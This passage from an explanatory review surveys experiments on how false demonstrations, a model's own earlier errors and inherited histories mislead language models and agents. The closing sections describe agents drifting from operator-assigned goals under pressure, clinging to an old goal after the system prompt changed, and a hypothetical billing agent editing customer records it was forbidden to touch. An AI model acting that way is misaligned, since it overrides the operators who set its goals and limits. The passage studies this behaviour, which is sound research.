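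False answers did the most harm in the coin task, where the answer is always yes or no and a model can learn to reverse it, as even an 8-billion-parameter model did. The mathematics result is harder to explain by rule learning, because the false answers there were random numbers. Perhaps the models learned that an answer need not follow from the reasoning before it. Under the Bayesian account in the previous section, they could also have inferred that the source was careless without learning any particular mistake.

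The results with four or five examples are somewhat reassuring for an agent that retrieves a handful of past runs. But Yang and colleagues used the same examples for every question in a dataset, and a single flawed run may do more harm when the agent retrieves it because it closely resembles the task.

Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, came closer to an agent's situation by having GPT-3.5 write its own examples. For each school mathematics problem, the model first made up five similar problems with solutions and then answered the original. The researchers checked the examples by hand for 20 problems that the model got right and 20 that it got wrong:

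| Errors among the five examples | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 |
| One or two examples wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Three or four wrong | 3 | 7 |
| All five wrong | 3 | 6 |

The association between bad examples and wrong answers is strong, but hard problems could have produced both. Ruling this out would require a control that uses the same problems with corrected examples. The type of error also seems to matter. When the answer was right despite flawed examples, the flaws were often mistakes in arithmetic, in copying out the answer or in the made-up question, and less often errors of logic. In two cases, good examples preceded a wrong answer. The researchers' general explanation for such failures is that the examples are too easy or don't match the problem closely enough.

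### Correct examples that hurt

Correct examples can also mislead. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, took sentences from film reviews such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", changed "can" to "can't", and changed the label from positive to negative to match. Each prompt contained 32 examples, an explicit instruction to judge sentiment, and an ordinary sentence to classify. When all 32 examples were edited this way, the accuracy of Llama 2 7B fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, not far above guessing, and that of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%.

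Every label in these prompts was correct, but words like "wonderful" now appeared with the label "negative". For a model that gives such words more weight than "can't", this has the same effect as flipping the labels. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the edited examples make reversal look like part of the task, so the model reverses sentences that don't need it. Replacing examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" did little damage, so the cause was not just a shortage of normal examples.

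They separate the correctness of an example from its usefulness, which they define as

usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it

An example's usefulness depends on the question and on the other examples in the prompt, so checking the example alone cannot establish it. A common safeguard in agent memory is to store only successful runs, but a successful run can still hurt performance on a task that looks similar yet needs a different method.

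The order of the examples also mattered, though not consistently. When 28 of the 32 examples were edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% with the edited examples closest to the question and 72.9% with the order shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when the edited examples came at the start.

Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that the same human-written example could lead a model to the right answer on one question and the wrong answer on another. They gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, either eight worked examples or one. On school mathematics, it scored about 60% with all eight, about 52% with one picked at random, and about 83% with one "positive" example, meaning one that led to the right answer on that question. The 83% score overstates the benefit of using a single example, because the researchers could identify positive examples only after seeing the results. This amounts to giving the model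 eight attempts and keeping a successful one.

They also report that adding more positive examples lowered accuracy on easy questions and adding more "negative" ones raised it on hard questions. They take this as a sign that examples interfere with each other. But accuracy is by definition 100% with a single positive example and zero with a single negative one, so any change had to go in the direction they observed.

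Some models that read images do much worse as correct examples accumulate. In Rostami (2026), *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, the small open model Qwen2-VL-2B sorted photographs into four categories with 94% accuracy when given no examples, but only 38% when given 64 correctly labelled ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy also collapsed, although other models held steady. One warning sign is that a model repeats the label of the last example more often.

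Rostami traced the collapse to a different part of the model than the copying heads Halawi and colleagues described. The test used made-up labels, which a model can learn only from the examples. Adding a small trained component to the early and middle layers, and to the part that feeds images into the language model, raised accuracy from 39% to 91%. A component of equal size in the late layers did not help. The image models seem to fail at combining the examples, whereas GPT-J processed its false examples well enough to copy them.

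### Newer models and reasoning models

Current models still follow false examples when the examples all fit the same rule. The best models are much harder to mislead with examples that are correct but unusual. It is unclear whether a scratchpad protects models from false examples.

Qiu and colleagues found that the negated examples on film reviews barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026, but lowered the accuracy of smaller models in the same families. On a logic test, they added distracting facts to the example problems and shuffled the premises, leaving the reasoning and answers valid. With all eight examples altered, accuracy on hard problems fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5 27B.

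Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, found far less resistance when the examples themselves were false. Their test has 3,500 questions based on 700 bogus theories in fields from physics to history. In one question, the user presents a personal law of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three examples that apply it. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The correct answer is 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons, but the false law gives 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons.

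GPT-5.6 Sol did best of six recent models, giving the true answer on 50% of questions and the false-law answer on 40%. The other five gave the false-law answer more often than the true one. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the false-law answer 82% of the time and the true answer 13%.

These figures probably overstate how much the examples alone mislead models. The user in the mechanics question also claims that the false law applies to real objects, so a model could be deferring to the user. Li, Liu and colleagues separated the two influences in the Qwen3 base models, which have had no training as assistants. They measured the share of true answers among those that were either true or followed the false law. Removing the examples raised that share by 30 percentage points on average, removing the user's statement by 8, and removing both by 44, so the examples accounted for most of the effect in these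 models. The scores for the six newer models are for the full prompt only, so the cause of their errors is less certain.

The automatic scoring may also slightly underrate models that discuss both answers before choosing. In a sample of such responses, it matched human judgments on all 43 that settled on the false law, but on only 47 of the 54 that settled on the true answer. Correcting for an error of this size would still leave Gemini 3.5 Flash with a poor result.

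Larger models did no better in this test. From the smallest Qwen3 base model to the 14-billion-parameter one, accuracy on ordinary in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%, while the share of true answers on the bogus theories fell slightly, from 28% to 24%. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' apparently opposite result. A model that is better at working out the rule behind its examples will find the true rule if the examples are correct, and the false one if they consistently illustrate a false rule. In the second case, the model needs a separate ability to judge whether the rule applies.

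Training can weaken or strengthen that ability. Symbol tuning, which trains a model on examples with arbitrary labels so that it relies more on the examples, cut the share of true answers in Qwen3 8B from 28% to 10%. Li, Liu and colleagues then trained the same model on a mixture of cases where the examples' rule applied and cases where it didn't, and the share rose to 34%. The mixture also improved the model's ordinary in-context learning. The share of true answers rose more in Llama 3.1 8B, from 21% to 43%, but that model still chose the false law more often than not.

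They also looked inside one model, Qwen3 4B, and found neurons in its last few layers that favoured the false answer when examples were present. This is weak support for the similar late-layer effect in GPT-J, because they searched only the last third of the network, and resetting the top 50 neurons changed the relative odds of the true answer by only about 7%.

Reasoning models might do better because they can use a scratchpad to check an example before relying on it. The evidence so far is indirect. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five small and medium-sized reasoning models long, high-quality solutions to problems like the one they had to solve. Accuracy fell in every model. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On a set of hard science questions, three examples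 lowered accuracy by 4–8%. The individual AIME figures are rough because the competition has only 30 problems. The long solutions also lengthened the context, which could account for some of the decline.

The errors suggest that copying was part of the cause. One example problem involved splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each sum to about 18. The new problem used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model reused the sums of 18 without working out what divisibility required. In another test, two of the models wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad with an example in view, then answered with the example removed. They did better than when the example stayed in view, but worse than with no example. Presumably, their reasoning already included parts of the example that did not fit the new problem.

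Reasoning looks more helpful in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), which gave models a task description along with examples that could contradict it. When the prompt also explained what would hold if the description was wrong, models that reasoned first relied less on a contradicted description. Four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, made predictions close to those of the study's reference predictor. Opus 4.6's predictions were less close without reasoning. But in this study, the examples revealed the error in the description. A model whose reasoning leads it to trust examples over a doubtful description could follow false examples just as faithfully.

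Training models to ignore examples would also be unwise, because an agent must be able to learn from examples to benefit from its own successful runs. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra had to work out positions on a graph whose points were named after fruits. With 32 correct examples and its reasoning switched off, it scored above 80%, and the paper's controls indicate that it did more than rule out wrong answers. A more direct test of whether reasoning makes an agent safer would give one current model the same false examples with its scratchpad on and off, and compare both results with those for correct examples of equal length.

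## Experiments that alter a model's earlier answers

Most of the examples in an agent's history are the agent's own earlier answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that a model's mistakes can lead it into new ones. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, asking whether a number was prime, whether any senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities.

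Both models opened with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A model can't reliably work out answers like these in the single step it takes to produce a token, so the first word was often wrong. The model then generated false reasons to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors, although their product is 9,685.

Zhang and colleagues put each false reason to the same model in a new session, asking for example whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model makes a false claim to fit an earlier mistake, although it can recognise the claim as false when asked about it separately. The percentages may be somewhat too high because the correct answer was always "no", so a model that leaned towards "no" would have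 scored well without checking anything.

Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. They made none on the senator questions, and erred on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. But mistakes in the reasoning could snowball too. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrong, its explanation included a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

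### The running-sum experiments

Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the history of their running-sum task, whereas Zhang and colleagues observed mistakes that the models made by themselves. In the running-sum task, the prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model replies with only the new total. The prompt supplies every fact and the user supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry it out.

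The tests covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models could easily look up numbers or add pairs of numbers, even over long runs, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of a total.

Sinha and colleagues then varied the share of wrong answers in the history and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy declined as the context grew longer, but the decline was smaller in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still nearly perfect at turn 100.

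Self-conditioning persisted even in the very large models, whose accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues report that the effect grew with model size, which fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning. A buyer who chooses a larger model because it handles long documents well therefore can't assume that it will recover from its own mistakes.

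To see how far this applies to real agents, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them. They estimate that failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game of household tasks). These percentages don't show how many runs would have succeeded with a clean history, because an agent may also repeat a failed search when it has no better idea.

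### Reasoning and deleted scratchpads

With reasoning enabled, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue patterns in their context. Alternatively, the test setup may have protected the models by deleting their scratchpad after each turn, which left them only their earlier numerical answers and no earlier reasoning to follow.

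The scratchpads that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. Presumably, the models added up the numbers again from the user's messages, so a wrong total in the history could not mislead them. A model can avoid the error this way only if its context still contains everything needed to redo the work. The billing agent would have to run the tests again, and it has no reason to while its history records them as passed. Some agents also keep their scratchpads between tool calls, so they reread their flawed reasoning along with its result.

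Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an ordinary model to write out its steps before answering, provides a partial check. When Sinha and colleagues deleted the earlier steps from the history, the models soon stopped writing steps despite the instruction, so the researchers left the steps in. But changing only the final answers left correct working above a wrong number, which might teach a model to disregard its working. The researchers therefore also generated complete histories by program, with errors in the working itself. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

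Writing out the steps is therefore not enough to protect a model from its earlier errors. It is unclear whether training or the deletion of old scratchpads protected Qwen3, because the complete histories were tested on Gemma 3, which differs from Qwen3's reasoning mode in both respects. Testing one reasoning model on the same wrong history, once with its old scratchpads kept and once with them deleted, would separate the two explanations.

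When asked to check its previous total before each new answer, Gemma 3 did better in the early turns, but the checks used up its context window and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 in reasoning mode hardly benefited from the checks and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during them.

Gemma 3 12B did better when it could see only its most recent turns, and the shorter this sliding window was, the longer the model lasted. Part of the gain could come from the shorter context, which matters for a model of this size. The method also suits the running sum unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from its earlier turns. An agent with a sliding window could lose the user's original request.

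### A counter that follows its last value

Serval used an even simpler running number. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning off, processed a ledger one record at a time for 400 steps. For each record, it had to write a count of the records so far, a code, the sum of two numbers, and a copied token. When its earlier answers were not altered, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Adding one is apparently so easy that the model never began the decline that Sinha and colleagues saw.

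But when Serval raised one number in the history by ten, all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. In a second set of 20 runs, the line "last valid counter = N", with the true value, appeared before every later message, and all 20 returned to the correct count within two steps.

Irrelevant text could also start an error. When Serval put unrelated prose and fake codes before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs and seldom recovered. On one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count. The irrelevant text caused the first error and the model's own history then preserved it, so two of the causes of decline acted in sequence. Someone reading the log at step 300 would see only a long series of wrong numbers.

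In a shorter test of 200 steps, the same irrelevant text caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. When neutral text as long as the reminder was added, 19 of 20 runs had errors, but none did when the exact reminder came before every message. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later relapsed, and six recovered only briefly or not at all. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge whether the reminder worked. An agent would also need a source for the true value, which Serval's program always had.

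Not every late mistake came from an earlier one. The model also had to flag records it had already seen, and it got worse at this after step 200. Serval recalculated the error rate using only steps with no previous mistake of any kind. The rate still rose from about 0.1% to just over 1% on each of two machines, although this increase is based on five late errors per machine. By then the model had more codes to remember, and some of the repeats were 150 or 300 steps apart.

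### Instructions given in pieces

People use chatbots to develop an answer over several messages more often than to keep a total. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studied this use by splitting instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies the facts one message at a time. If the melting comes last, a model may already have answered three hours and has to change its answer to five.

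"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested fifteen models on instructions that were split into pieces and revealed over several turns. The 600 instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarising documents. A small language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Across more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction came over several turns than when it came whole. Giving all the pieces at once as a list preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions explains little of the loss.

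The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero made single-message answers much more consistent but had little effect on conversations that split the instruction across messages. A one-word difference early on could change the rest of the conversation.

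In two models, they also tried repeating the information. The scores below are averages over four of the tasks.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Complete, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, with everything repeated in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
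| One piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The final message in the fourth row contains the same information as the list in the second, but the scores are 18 and 14 points lower. Something in the preceding conversation must lower them. It can't be that the information was scattered over several messages, since the model gets it all together at the end. The model's own replies could be the cause, but so could the longer context or the user's earlier, incomplete requests.

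Laban and colleagues suspect that answering too early lowers models' scores. In the code and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Later drafts also grew longer, as if the model were patching its first attempt, and even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction. These patterns fit the idea that models hold on to early guesses, but instructions that invite an early guess may also be harder to follow correctly.

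Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the other models, keeping 64% and 61% of their scores. This makes Qwen3's result on running sums less reassuring. In the split conversations, the visible replies contained whole drafts and assumptions about missing details, so the models would still have had plenty to copy if their scratchpads had been deleted.

The simulated users always supplied all the facts eventually and never gave up or changed their minds, so Laban and colleagues think models probably do worse in real conversations. But real users can point out a mistake, and many of their requests don't depend on a previous draft. When the researchers split a translation task so that each message added new sentences, the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't drop, because they could translate each part separately.

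### Removing the model's replies from real chats

Editing only the model's side of a conversation shows more directly what its replies contribute. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real chats from two public collections. Four models, from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.2, answered users' follow-up messages with either the full history or different parts of it removed. GPT-5 judged which answer was better and agreed with human judges at least 90% of the time.

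One-sentence summaries of the models' earlier replies often worked better than the full replies. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping the whole history. Replacing all replies with a placeholder made answers modestly worse, and deleting the users' messages as well made them much worse. The models could do without much of the history partly because 36.4% of the later requests made sense by themselves.

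The replies in these histories came from the original chats, so most were written by a chatbot other than the model being tested. When Huang and colleagues had each model continue from its own replies, leaving those replies out often worked about as well as keeping them. On split arithmetic problems like those of Laban and colleagues, leaving out the model's replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

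Some of the errors are easy to trace. In one chat, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when the earlier code was left out of its context, but when it was included, the model carried over a UMAP setting that caused a bug. Huang and colleagues call such carry-over "context pollution", and a model they used as an annotator found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). That count includes unwanted style and ignored instructions as well as factual errors.

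They then replaced the earlier replies with random encyclopedia text or code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 retested cases still showed pollution. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can hardly carry over an error from a reply that has been removed. The test shows that the length of the earlier replies alone doesn't produce these particular errors, but it doesn't show that the new answers were better.

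### Neutral replies in 2,973 conversations

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in the style of Laban and colleagues, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. They left the user's messages unchanged. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average correctness score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

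The small average gain of 0.027 combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 for calling software functions but fell by 0.133 for writing code. This is presumably because a half-finished program contains work worth keeping, whereas a model can easily write a function call afresh from the user's messages. Averaged over all tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149, while the other four models gained.

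Individual conversations show the same mixed results. Among those scored as either right or wrong, neutral replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. About half the failures were reversed, but there were more than twice as many initial successes as failures, so the net gain was 108 of 1,924 conversations, or less than 6%.

The shorter history doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues compared replacing the original reply with a single "Acknowledged" and with the word repeated to match the reply's length. The gains were 0.069 and 0.068, respectively. However, they matched length in words, so the number of tokens could still differ considerably.

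### Single replies and unedited replays

Li and colleagues also looked for individual replies that lowered the final score. They selected 237 conversations in which a model had done well with the complete instruction but worse with the split one. They tested each earlier reply separately, replacing it with "Acknowledged" and having the model rewrite all its later replies. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. Among the 157 conversations scored as right or wrong, 48.4% had at least one replacement that turned failure into success.

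Those percentages say less about the edits than they appear to. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so a failed conversation may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. Each conversation also had about six replies to replace, and therefore about six chances to succeed. If every new attempt had a 10% chance of success by luck alone, the share of conversations with at least one success would be

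1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

which is almost the reported 48.4%, without any effect from the edits. (This treats the attempts as independent, which they are not quite.) Luck did play a part in the experiment. Li and colleagues twice repeated the most influential replacement in 60 conversations, with the temperature at zero, and the result changed between better, unchanged and worse in 17 of them.

Choosing conversations that have already failed also biases the results. A new attempt can only match the failure or improve on it, so any harm from the edit goes undetected, and successes that happen by chance count in the edit's favour.

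An unedited replay removes these problems. For each edited version, the researchers also restart from the same point with the original reply in place and let the model write everything after it. Both versions get a fresh attempt, so luck should help them equally. Li and colleagues did this for 40 conversations with Qwen3 14B, giving 219 pairs of replays. The edited version did better in 57 pairs, worse in 35 and the same in 127.

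The average gain over the unedited replay was 0.085 (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). The gain over the original results in the full set of 237 conversations was 0.148. Because the samples differ, the gap between the two figures only roughly indicates how much of the larger gain was due to chance. The smaller figure is more trustworthy evidence that single replies can do harm, though it comes from one fairly small model.

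Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 over an unedited replay. This is over ten times the average gain in the main experiment, mainly because these conversations had gone badly. Starting again from the user's messages can help a lot in a failed conversation, but such conversations are hard to recognise in a deployed system, where the right answer isn't known. A reply's position gives little help in finding the harmful ones, because they were not concentrated near the end.

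In their filler test, Huang and colleagues also did not regenerate replies from the unedited history as a control. They regenerated only replies the annotator had already flagged, and some of those would probably have lost the flag on a second attempt even with the original history.

### Planting right and wrong replies

Removing a reply removes anything useful in it along with any error. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) removed replies and also planted right and wrong answers. Their models received a short video as 24 still frames and had to identify an object or moment the user had in mind. The clues, such as "It collides with something blue", arrived either all together or one per message. The order of the clues was fixed, so no simulated user could react to the model's mistakes.

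Across 18 models, accuracy was 97% of the level with ordinary prose when the clues came in a single list, but 75% of that level when they came one per message. Suresh and colleagues then edited the earlier replies of six of the models and had each model answer the last message again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 3,218 questions, averaged over five tasks.

| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | Replaced with "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
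|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

Inserting a wrong answer lowered GPT-4.1's score by 2.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by 28.9, compared with keeping the model's own earlier replies. Because those replies already included wrong guesses, the drop was larger when compared with having no earlier replies at all, at about 8 points for GPT-4.1 and 35 for Qwen3-VL-8B. When the right answer was inserted, the model could copy it, so those results measure copying rather than understanding. Qwen3-VL-8B repeated a right answer as readily as a wrong one, and GPT-4.1 was much less affected by either.

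The wrong answers lowered accuracy even though the evidence against them was still in view. To measure how much the models used that evidence, Suresh and colleagues greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant event or the same number of other frames. When all the clues came in one message, greying out the relevant frames lowered accuracy by 15.0 points more than greying out the others. With the model's own replies in the history, the difference was only 5.7 points, and deleting the replies brought it back up to 13.7. The smaller difference could partly reflect lower accuracy, which left less room for a drop, but the models also seem to have relied on their earlier replies instead of checking the video again.

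The "Noted." column shows that neutral text can itself affect accuracy. Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 7.9% because the filler acted as a demonstration, and the model answered 2,126 of the 3,218 questions with "Noted." If "Acknowledged" sometimes had a similar effect on Li and colleagues' models, their average of 0.027 understates the harm done by the original replies.

### Why the effects differ so much

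The large effects in the running-sum task and the small average gain in conversations come from different changes to the history. Sinha and colleagues turned correct answers into wrong ones and kept everything else the same. Li and colleagues removed good and bad replies together, so their average combines the benefit of losing the bad replies with the harm of losing the good ones. The planted answers in the video test, which are closer to Sinha and colleagues' method, also had large effects in most models.

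The two settings also differ in how many earlier answers are wrong. Sinha and colleagues could make all of them wrong, which gives a model strong evidence that more errors should follow. An ordinary conversation may contain one wrong assumption among several sound replies. The artificial task measures how strongly a model can respond to errors, while the conversations come closer to measuring how much that response matters in normal use.

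Tasks also vary in how much the next answer depends on the last. In the ledger, the obvious way to get the next count was to continue from the model's previous one. In the split conversations, the user's messages contained everything needed for a fresh answer, so deleting the model's replies could completely undo a mistake. How strongly a model tends to copy its earlier answers also seems to matter. OpenAI's o3 lost over a third of its score in Laban and colleagues' conversations, where its replies were often full drafts, but only about 6% in the video test, where most answers were a name or a time.

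Editing earlier replies does less to correct a software agent than a chatbot. Deleting the billing agent's statement that the fix works would remove one reason to trust the function. But the program would still contain the faulty function and the changes the agent had built on it, and these would affect the next tool result.

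## Experiments that plant earlier misconduct or an abandoned goal

An agent's history also contains evidence of its goals and what it is willing to do. Suppose the company told the billing agent not to edit customer records, but the agent edited some at an earlier step to make an invoice come out right. When the next invoice is wrong, it may edit the records again. This differs from reusing the faulty rounding fix because the agent would be copying a standard of conduct rather than an answer.

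A wrong answer conflicts with some fact, so a test or a recalculation can expose it. An agent that pursues the wrong goal may get every fact right, and its tool calls will still succeed. Only the original instruction shows that something is wrong, and the agent may doubt that it still applies, since users sometimes change their minds. A bad standard of conduct can also affect tasks unrelated to the first.

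### Taking over a run that has drifted

Goal drift is a departure from an assigned goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agent buys and sells stocks every quarter and is instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails from stakeholders press it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

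Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and five newer models, two of them both with and without reasoning. They score drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)

where S is the share of the budget in stocks that suit the assigned goal and M is the share in stocks that suit the other goal. If an agent has 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2. A score of 0 means full adherence and 1 means that the agent has completely gone over to the other goal.

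With profit as the goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted towards green investments, for ten steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also drifted. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. The drift resembles self-conditioning, except that another model wrote the history.

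A second experiment gave the agent two-phase instructions. It first had to cut emissions until the fund fell below a set limit, which took 16 or 32 steps, and then switch to profit without a reminder. The newer models all detected when to switch when working from their own histories, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted afterwards. They had more difficulty when they took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps after both the short and the long first phase. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only after the short one, and the other models did so after neither.

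### Drift or unsold stocks?

Many of the models that failed to reach zero drift in the two-phase test spent each new budget correctly, on profitable companies, but kept the green holdings that GPT-4o-mini had left them. Menon and colleagues count keeping those holdings as drift because the instructions say that existing investments must serve the current goal too. In one of its own runs, Qwen3-235B named two green stocks as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

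Unsold stocks can have a large effect on the drift score. Suppose one agent spends 30 equal budgets on the wrong stocks, and its successor spends the next ten on the right ones without selling anything. If prices don't change, three quarters of the fund is still in the wrong stocks, so the successor's drift score is 0.75. Arike and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring purchases and unsold holdings separately.

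Unsold stocks don't fully explain the drift. After taking over the drifted run, Qwen3-235B also adopted GPT-4o-mini's justifications and wrote about the fund's commitment to sustainability as if that were its goal.

Unclear instructions account for some of the rest. Menon and colleagues had added a line to the original instructions clarifying that the agent should sell old investments that were no longer the best choice. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal after taking over the drifted run only when the instructions included this line. The line made little difference to the other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it.

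The main takeover result also depends on a single GPT-4o-mini run. Menon and colleagues used ten random seeds per model, which varied the stocks on offer and the messages the agent received. The inherited history was the same each time, so the results can't show whether a different drifted run would have had the same effect. The experiment also changes both the transcript and the portfolio. Giving a model the same green portfolio without GPT-4o-mini's messages would show how much of the drift comes from reading them.

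### Reversed goals and a hospital queue

Menon and colleagues suspected that models might follow their own histories even more closely. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions at the top of the context) to minimising emissions. Nothing later in the context mentioned the change. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched to the new goal.

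In one successful run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate all along. This was false, since its earlier purchases had followed the instructions in force at the time. The models that failed may not have noticed that the system prompt had changed, and real operators would be unlikely to change it without saying so. The test also has no comparison in which another model wrote the same history, so it can't show whether authorship matters.

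Menon and colleagues tested whether models resist drift because they generally prioritize the system prompt. The system prompt set profit as the goal, and the user immediately asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had drifted in most of the other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed. How often a model follows the system prompt over the user is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will abandon an inherited goal.

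Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room. The agent's assigned goal was to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity pressured it to treat the sickest first. Drift here is the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient is placed first. With two insured and two uninsured patients there are four pairs, so moving one uninsured patient to the front of a correctly ordered queue gives a drift of 2/4 = 0.5. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. In the two-phase version, Gemini 2.5 Flash also failed to recover fully.

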